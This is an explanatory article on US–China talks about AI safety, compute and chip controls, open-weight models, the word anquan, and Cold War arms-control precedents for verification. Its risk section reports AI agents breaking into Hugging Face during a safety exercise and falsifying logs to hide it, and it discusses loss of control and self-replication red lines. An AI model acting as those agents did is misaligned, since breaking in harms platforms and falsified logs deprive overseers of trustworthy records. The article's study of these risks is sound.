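# US–China dialogue on AI safety and the prospects for a shared governance framework

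## The two countries, their forums and the risks under discussion

The US–China dialogue on AI safety is a series of talks about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), some between governments and some between scientists and former officials. The official talks began under President Biden, stopped when he left office, and started again in 2026 under Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They have produced little that could be called a rule, only an understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024 and a promise in September 2026 to keep talking and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. It is unclear whether the two governments can agree on a shared governance framework, meaning common rules for the most powerful AI systems and a way for each country to check whether the other is following them.

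### Models, chips and weights

Most of the argument is about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in early 2025 would not count now. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The Next Web (2026) counts 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from China, which had doubled its count in a year. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and the two countries' share is even larger among the most capable models. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the computing power behind the leading models and finds that the two countries account for nearly all of it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore cover almost every frontier developer, but if either country stayed out, its companies could carry on as before.

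*Compute* is the processing power that goes into training or running AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The unit is the *FLOP* (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as one multiplication. Add up every operation in a training run and the total gives a rough measure of the model's scale. FLOP per second, often written FLOP/s, is something else, namely the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running 10,000 of them flat out for 100 days gives:

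10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Regulators like such totals because developers can calculate them before training starts. But the total is only a proxy for what the finished model can do. The Trump administration took a different approach in a June 2026 executive order. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, security agencies will use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".

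The United States has far more AI computing power than China. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes for itself. The gap is wider when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold over 70 per cent of the world total, while all Chinese companies together hold just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure is too low because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, but Epoch doubts that smuggling could come close to closing the gap. China's own industry cannot close it soon either, as Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

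The US government also has a large say in where the best chips go, and has restricted sales to China since 2022. The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen* describes new curbs in November 2026 that extend to remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Chinese models are nonetheless only three to nine months behind, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

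The two industries also distribute their models differently. A trained model is an enormous collection of numbers called weights, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Customers use these closed models through an app, and the company can monitor their use, refuse requests or withdraw the model. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter these *open-weight models*. (Open-source is a stricter term, since it implies that outsiders can also study how the developer built the model.) Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that Chinese developers do this partly because of the shortage of chips. A company that cannot serve every customer itself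 can let others run the model in their own data centres.

The strategy has worked. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and all open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenAI and Google also offer open-weight models below their top tier, and ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as wanting more of them. Still, the split between Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones matters for safety. A rule requiring developers to cut off access to a model found to be dangerous makes sense for a closed model, but it comes too late for an open-weight one because others already have copies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks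 and What to do About Them*, find growing concern about the abuse of open models in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which an influential Chinese standards body issued in September 2025.

### Four kinds of risk

Officials who talk about AI risk may mean any of four problems, and a measure against one can be useless against another.

*Misuse* is the simplest risk. Someone uses a model that works as its makers intended to do harm, as when a terrorist group asks for help building a radiological weapon. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have been checking the models of Anthropic, an American developer, for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. There is concern in Beijing too. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, cites a statement from the chair of the World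 AI Conference in Shanghai supporting more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations and criminal networks. Rivals can discuss this risk fairly easily, since neither gains when a third party gets a radiological weapon.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a small real case, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Researchers fear a much larger loss of control, often involving *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, with little human involvement. Chinese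 scientists have raised this concern too. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) cites a 2021 paper on the subject co-written by Wen Gao, who heads a major Chinese laboratory and is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI.

*Military escalation* can happen without a criminal or a runaway system. An AI program in a nuclear early-warning network could mistake a sensor fault for incoming missiles, and officers with minutes to decide could believe it. The danger comes from where the armed forces have put the software and how little time it leaves them. Biden and Xi addressed part of this risk in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Press accounts sometimes overstate the scope of this statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and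 China to talk* (2026) describes it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would cover many computer systems beyond those used in the decision itself.

The fourth kind is the *accident that looks like an attack*. Chan's example, in the VOA article, is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in Chengdu and the AI agent were American, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and could not quickly tell whether the US government was behind it. The Hugging Face break-in could have been mistaken for a government attack in the same way if the platform had been Chinese. This risk is the main argument for the incident channel, the warning line that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026.

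In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents line by line, in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy. This is encouraging, but they collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden order that supplied much of the American material. The agreement they highlight also concerns matters such as transparency and reliability, rather than nuclear warning systems. The newer official texts overlap less closely. Trump's June 2026 order is mostly about hacking, whereas China's Framework 2.0 also covers biological, chemical and nuclear misuse and loss of control.

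### Where they meet, and what can come of it

A *multilateral summit* brings many governments together for a day or two and normally ends in a declaration. China signed the best-known one, the Bletchley Declaration, at a British summit in November 2023, along with 28 other parties, including the United States. Sheehan notes that it placed no new requirements on its signatories. Companies can also make commitments at summits, whether or not their governments do. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' voluntary safety commitments, although China did not join the governments' statement.

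The *UN process* is slower and open to every member state. It usually produces General Assembly resolutions, which are recommendations. The United States led one on AI in 2024, and China co-sponsored it. The UN has since created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments debate, and an Independent International Scientific Panel. In principle, UN members could also negotiate a treaty, but it would bind only the states that ratified it. The two governments disagree about how large a role the UN should have. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, China prefers the UN as the central forum, while Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised global control of AI. In July 2026, China also launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai.

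*Official dialogue*, which diplomats call Track I, takes place between representatives who can commit their governments. The first round on AI was in Geneva in May 2024. The current dialogue is called the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general since September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November.

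Talks of this kind have the widest range of possible results. The least ambitious is an agreement to meet again, followed by a joint statement and then a *confidence-building measure*, a limited step such as a notification or a visit that helps rivals avoid misreading each other without limiting what either can build. The incident channel would be one, as would the faster work on military crisis communications that ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports from the same summit. The most ambitious result is a treaty, which binds in international law and needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. Anything less than a treaty depends heavily on who is president, and the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration. Asia Society expects a mixture of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures over the next year or two, but no arms-control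 treaty.

The two countries' AI safety bodies are poorly matched for technical exchanges. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government agency that tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with their developers. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

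*Unofficial dialogue*, or Track II, takes place between scientists, scholars and former officials, who cannot commit their governments to anything. It can produce a joint statement or a draft text, or just help participants get to know their counterparts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, have proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. Such talks may carry more weight in Beijing than in Washington. Sheehan observes that Chinese academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and help to shape policy, while company executives tend to dominate the American debate.

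### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

Comparing Chinese and American texts raises a translation problem because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which usually have different meanings in English. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes safety, which concerns whether a system will harm its surroundings, from security, which concerns whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a turn towards crime and national security, but standard Chinese would use *anquan* in both names. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to adopt a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

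The Communist Party uses the word even more broadly. Hellström, in *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms, explains that state security refers to the party's hold on power and covers political, military, economic, cultural and information security as well as social stability. A Chinese regulator can therefore use *anquan* for a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb, a server that leaks data and an answer that offends the party. Translators must choose between "safety" and "security". The translator of CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) used "security" for most of the document and explained the choice in a note, while Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context does not make the meaning clear.

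China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) shows how the Chinese term *anquan* can be misread. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge that used *anquan* in its Chinese title and "AI safety and security" in the English version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw in the pledge a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards. But ten of the signatories also contributed to standards that China's internet regulator released a few months later, again in the name of *anquan*. Those standards cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A companion set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

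A Chinese promise of AI safety can therefore include a promise to censor, though the context often shows whether it does. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the sentence came in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while AI-generated content was in another section. In that context, *anquan* almost certainly means protection against large-scale harm. The dangers that two texts list are a better basis for comparing them than the word itself. This also applies to joint statements, since the two governments could both commit to "AI safety" and mean different things by it. The Lima statement avoids this problem because its key phrase, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, uses neither "safety" nor *anquan*.

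### Chronology, 2023–2026

- **November 2023:** The United States and China sign the Bletchley Declaration in Britain.
- **November 2023:** Biden and Xi discuss the dangers of AI at Woodside, California.
- **May 2024:** The two governments hold their first official AI talks, in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** In Lima, Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **July 2025:** China publishes a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes WAICO.
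- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and China announces new government talks on AI.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order creating voluntary, classified testing of frontier models.
- **July 2026:** China launches WAICO in Shanghai.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree on the Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel.
- **November 2026:** The United States tightens its chip restrictions, including on remote access.

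## How Cold War rivals limited dangerous weapons, 1945–1993

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for more than forty years over weapons that could have destroyed them both. Their first attempt failed, and Moscow secretly broke one of the treaties it later signed. Yet by the end of 1988, Soviet inspectors were living beside a rocket plant in Utah, and American inspectors were living beside one in the Soviet town of Votkinsk. Many proposals for an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing borrow from this history, so it matters which of the old agreements worked and whether AI is enough like missiles or plutonium for the same methods to work again.

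### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its State Department drew up a plan to give them up. A panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, developed most of it. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the panel assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the world's uranium and plutonium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, which the Authority would supply with fuel. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

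Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the original report left out penalties because its writers did not want to suggest that they mistrusted Moscow. In his speech, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington would learn Soviet secrets before giving up much of its own and could then walk away.

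Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the steps. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. The veto would stay. Both governments had understandable fears. Soviet leaders thought Baruch's plan would preserve the American monopoly, while American officials, who were sending their own troops home, did not want to give up the bomb while a large Soviet army remained in Europe.

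On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

A fairer offer might not have succeeded either. Drawing on papers from Stalin's archive, the historian David Holloway reports in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin made a concession in November 1946, when he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. But in August 1945 he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe add that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The American lead was therefore only one of several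 reasons the plan failed. Writers on AI often treat the plan as a warning against offers that lock in one country's lead, and that warning is still reasonable.

### The hotline and shared safety ideas

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little about nuclear weapons until after October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and the two countries came close to war. During the crisis, an urgent letter from one leader could take half a day to reach the other. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct line between their capitals. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes the line as a way to reduce the danger of accident, miscalculation or surprise attack.

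There was no red telephone. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) describes a telegraph circuit that ran for 10,000 miles through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to four American teletype machines in the Kremlin, which printed the incoming text. Neither side had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and either could check that the line worked by sending a test message. It proved useful. According to a commentary published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Washington used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. It came into use again in the 1973 war, and the two governments agreed to modernise it three times. (Washington and Beijing have hotlines too, with a much worse record.)

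The hotline did not oblige the United States or the Soviet Union to send a message. In September 1971 they made a separate agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could set off a nuclear weapon. The AI incident channel of 2026 resembles that agreement more than it resembles the hotline.

American officials also tried to make Soviet weapons safer. In the early 1960s the United States was fitting its warheads with permissive action links, coded locks that stop a crew from using a weapon without authorization. Washington wanted Moscow to have something similar, since a rogue Soviet officer could fire a warhead at an American city. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the American approach in a public speech, partly for Soviet listeners. The two governments signed no agreement on this, and Washington could not check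 whether Moscow followed the advice.

Sharing of this kind has limits. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear-safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, as summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), found that more complex technologies require engineers from the two countries to work together more closely, so each side risks exposing more. A government can describe the idea of a lock in a speech, but helping a rival to fit one means learning how the rival's warhead works, which takes a good deal of trust. The same may be true of AI safety. A laboratory can publish a method for testing models without much risk, but it could hardly help a competitor to secure a particular model without seeing some of that model's workings.

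### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Washington and Moscow both feared a world with dozens of nuclear powers, and in 1968 they backed a treaty to prevent it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them. The other members promised never to acquire any but could still use nuclear energy. Many of them worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets or burden their companies while American companies went uninspected. To ease this concern, nuclear-armed states volunteered to accept inspections at their own commercial plants.

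Civilian and military work overlap, which makes the promise hard to check. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can, after some rearrangement, enrich it for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore tracks the material itself. Baker (2023) explains the procedure in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Each country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors count and weigh the containers, take samples, and put seals and cameras on material that should stay where it is. They usually return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

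They do not have to measure everything precisely. Suppose that a plant has 1,000 cans of plutonium and someone takes 160 grams from each of 50 cans. The total is 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. A can picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of being untouched, so if inspectors measure *n* random cans, their chance of finding the theft is roughly:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Checking 45 cans gives about a 90 per cent chance of detection. Raising it to 95 per cent takes another 14 cans, and each further gain of the same size requires more cans than the last. The IAEA aims for 90 to 95 per cent with the most sensitive material.

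The method works well at the sites it covers. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from an inspected facility. But the original agreements gave inspectors very little power to look anywhere else. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and came close to a bomb before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the work. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement. According to experts Baker cites, the negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any hidden plants and governments would never let inspectors roam.

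The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program persuaded governments that stricter inspections were needed. The IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country at a day's notice and swab surfaces for particles of uranium. Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, but few governments have tested it, and inspectors still rely heavily on tips from intelligence agencies about where to look. No country has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a non-nuclear member of the NPT, though North Korea did so after withdrawing. The whole verification effort cost about $150 million in 2022, which is cheap by the standards of either the weapons or the AI industry.

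### The convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germs were a poor weapon for a country with nuclear ones. Soviet negotiators would not accept inspections on their territory, and the United States did not insist. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

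Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Moscow kept up the denial until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

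Inspection would have been difficult even with Soviet consent. The equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a violator can regrow a stockpile from a single hidden vial, so counting containers is of little use. Negotiators still spent much of the 1990s on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

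### Inspectors on site: missiles and chemical weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was much more intrusive. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a new missile that was mobile, accurate and able to reach all of western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station American missiles in Europe while offering talks (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2018). Moscow in turn feared American missiles that could hit Soviet command posts within minutes. The treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

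Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited the listed sites, and satellites and spies looked for anything missing from the lists. At a few assembly plants, teams of 30 monitors lived outside the fence and checked any outgoing load big enough to contain a banned missile.

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. Opening every canister would have settled the question, but it would also have given the Americans a close look at a modern missile that the treaty did not cover.

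So the negotiators decided to measure neutrons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes. Plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off fast neutrons, which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base for each type of missile and took readings of both, which the Soviet escorts confirmed and which became the benchmarks. On later visits the inspectors set up their detector outside each canister, and both sides recorded the results. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister.

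A tolerance of 50 per cent was enough because the detector only had to distinguish one warhead from three. If the benchmark at some point on the canister was 100 counts, for example, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass, while three similar warheads would give closer to 300. In practice the difference was less clear-cut, since readings also depended on how the warheads were arranged inside. The low precision was useful, because a more precise instrument might have revealed the design of Soviet warheads.

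A cheat might still have used shielding to fool the detector, so the American inspectors could also choose one canister at random and look inside, whatever the readings were. If a base had nine canisters and one of them hid an SS-20, the inspectors had a one-in-nine chance of finding it on each visit. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the neutron measurements were the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

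By the end of May 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated all the missiles they had declared under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty held for another two decades, until the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile. The United States withdrew in 2019. The treaty's inspection rights had expired before the accusation, so the dispute is weak evidence against inspections.

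The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993, allows inspections of private companies. Some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas are also used to make pesticides and inks, so companies that handle them in quantity must declare their activities and admit inspectors. Chemical firms worried that inspections would expose trade secrets. Several governments held trial inspections at working plants before finishing the text, and the final rules allow hosts to cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere on another member's territory, though no government used this right in the convention's first 25 years.

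Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes, in July 2023. The inspections did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013 but concealed part of its programme, and the convention's investigators later blamed its air force for several gas attacks.

### Why some agreements held

Fear started several of these negotiations. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet diplomat traced the NPT talks to the same event, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program did more to strengthen inspections than years of argument had. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) relies on this pattern when it argues that extreme shared risks can bring even rivals to cooperate. But fear did not produce an agreement in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, when only the United States had the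 bomb.

Rough equality between the rivals seems to have mattered too. A government that is behind will suspect that a limit is meant to keep it there, and its rival has less reason to accept one. An account published with the text of the *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* dates rough strategic parity to the mid-1970s, well before the agreement on the SS-20. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues make a similar argument about the NPT, which they think became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

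Outsiders also had to be able to count the weapons without learning too much about them. In 1972 Moscow refused inspections for fear of spying, so the first treaties on long-range missiles relied on what satellites could see. Inspectors gained access gradually, first to intermediate-range missiles and then, under a 1991 treaty, to the long-range ones that mattered more. Under the New START treaty of 2010, they could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid the warheads' shape. The IAEA had also gained access gradually, starting with research reactors. Governments would once have considered short-notice visits, now routine, an unacceptable breach of sovereignty.

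Years of technical preparation helped make the INF Treaty possible, but Soviet leaders accepted inspectors largely because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race that his country could not afford. Some of the technical work came later, including the neutron benchmarks, which date from a year after the treaty took effect. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributed. Good conditions also do not last. New START expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

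### How far the comparison with AI goes

The IAEA's accounts depend on stolen plutonium being missing from its container. A thief who copies the weights of an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and anyone can make further copies at almost no cost. Open-weight developers give copies away. In this respect a trained model is closer to anthrax than to plutonium, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the least encouraging of the precedents.

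Governments built and owned the first nuclear weapons, while private firms own most advanced AI and earn money from it. Banning the SS-20 took nothing away from civilians, but a limit on general-purpose AI could hold back medicine or software along with weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe also raise the less discussed problem that there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having, whereas more nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to strike back after any attack. Countries may therefore always see restraint on AI as a sacrifice.

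Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. A dangerous AI model emits no radiation for inspectors to measure. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside neural networks, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would have to accept.

Chips offer a way around some of these obstacles. They are physical, expensive and scarce, and their supply chain is more concentrated than uranium's. Baker therefore considers only agreements on training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips and, for each obstacle, looks for one at least as bad that a nuclear inspection system overcame. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are or let foreigners near valuable secrets, but Washington and Moscow revealed the locations of their nuclear bases,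 and inspectors were allowed near missiles and centrifuges, with precautions. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear plants, or less. In Baker's view, the obstacles become manageable if engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing code or data, and if governments start with a modest inspection system that they can expand when there is political will.

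The argument is careful, but it depends heavily on those two conditions. Baker matches each obstacle with a nuclear system that coped with it, but an AI agreement would face all of them at once. Nuclear inspectors never had to establish what a computer program was doing, and two years later Baker and colleagues found that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary tools. Eight kilograms of plutonium will always be enough for a bomb, but better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so negotiators would have to keep revising the threshold. Baker also says that governments will tolerate less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they worry about AI less.

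Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds. She reviewed 43 works that use it and argues that critics expect too close a match. In her view, nuclear history can supply a vocabulary, show which methods will not transfer (a direct copy of the IAEA, for example), and make ambitious proposals respectable because serious people once made bolder ones. This is a persuasive defence of studying the history, but it is weaker as evidence about treaties, partly because she included only works that drew explicit lessons for AI from nuclear experience. Writers who think there are no such lessons had little chance of being included.

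Parity is the hardest condition to judge for the United States and China. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but Chinese models are only months behind. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American advantage, and Beijing could object to it much as Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan. An equal ceiling on the size of training runs would remove much of the benefit of having more chips, so Washington would object. China also has less experience of being inspected. It did not join the NPT until 1992 and was never a party to the American–Soviet missile treaties, though it has admitted chemical weapons inspectors since 1997.

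## Earlier security cooperation between Washington and Beijing, 1994–2023

Before they began to talk about AI, the United States and China had tried a few years of exchanges between nuclear laboratories, a naval agreement, some hotlines and a promise about hacking. They have never agreed to cut their nuclear weapons, and neither has sent inspectors to count the other's missiles. Washington and Moscow built much more, but this record is more direct evidence of how the US and Chinese governments treat each other.

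### Nuclear laboratories

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the two countries' nuclear exchanges to friendships between physicists. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. In 1982, one of these physicists arranged for Harold Agnew, an earlier Los Alamos director, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew's hosts wanted help with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons that a Pentagon official had described publicly twenty years earlier, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was short-sighted.

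The Soviet collapse made American officials more willing to help because it showed how badly a nuclear power could lose track of its plutonium. When Hecker first went to Beijing, in 1994, he found almost no security at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre. He and his colleagues also suspected that an accident with the conventional explosive in a Chinese warhead could set off a nuclear explosion.

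In July 1994 the State Department approved exchanges between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, chiefly the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. Prindle (1998), a project manager at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories, describes the arrangement in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Officials from six American government bodies supervised the work. Each country contributed its own share, and the United States sent China no money, although it was paying for much of the equivalent work in Russia. Hecker had hoped to include basic science and warhead safety, but the State Department limited the early projects to arms control and the protection of nuclear material.

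The biggest project was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998, in a vault that held real nuclear material. The Chinese scientists provided the vault, the material, and instruments to measure the material without damaging it. The Americans brought sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. They wanted to show Chinese officials how the separate devices could work as one system, so that a thief would have to get past the alarms and also make the accounts balance.

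Both countries kept secrets. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mining, which would help monitors of a nuclear test ban tell quarry blasts from nuclear explosions. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would reveal the size of past explosions, Prindle reports. It had some reason to worry, since what American visitors learned about the tunnels at Lop Nur later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs, according to the American Foreign Service Association. Three of the five Americans who went there in 1990 worked in intelligence. In October 1994, CAEP tested a nuclear device without telling Hecker, who was touring its laboratories that week.

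### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China build better missiles. The committee soon widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China knew a great deal about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. The committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons, and it treated the laboratory exchanges as part of the problem.

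Beijing denied all the allegations, and the Arms Control Association quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that China had never stolen nuclear secrets from any country. Lawrence Livermore, another of the three American laboratories, published a rebuttal, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), which maintained that elaborate controls had been in place from the start.

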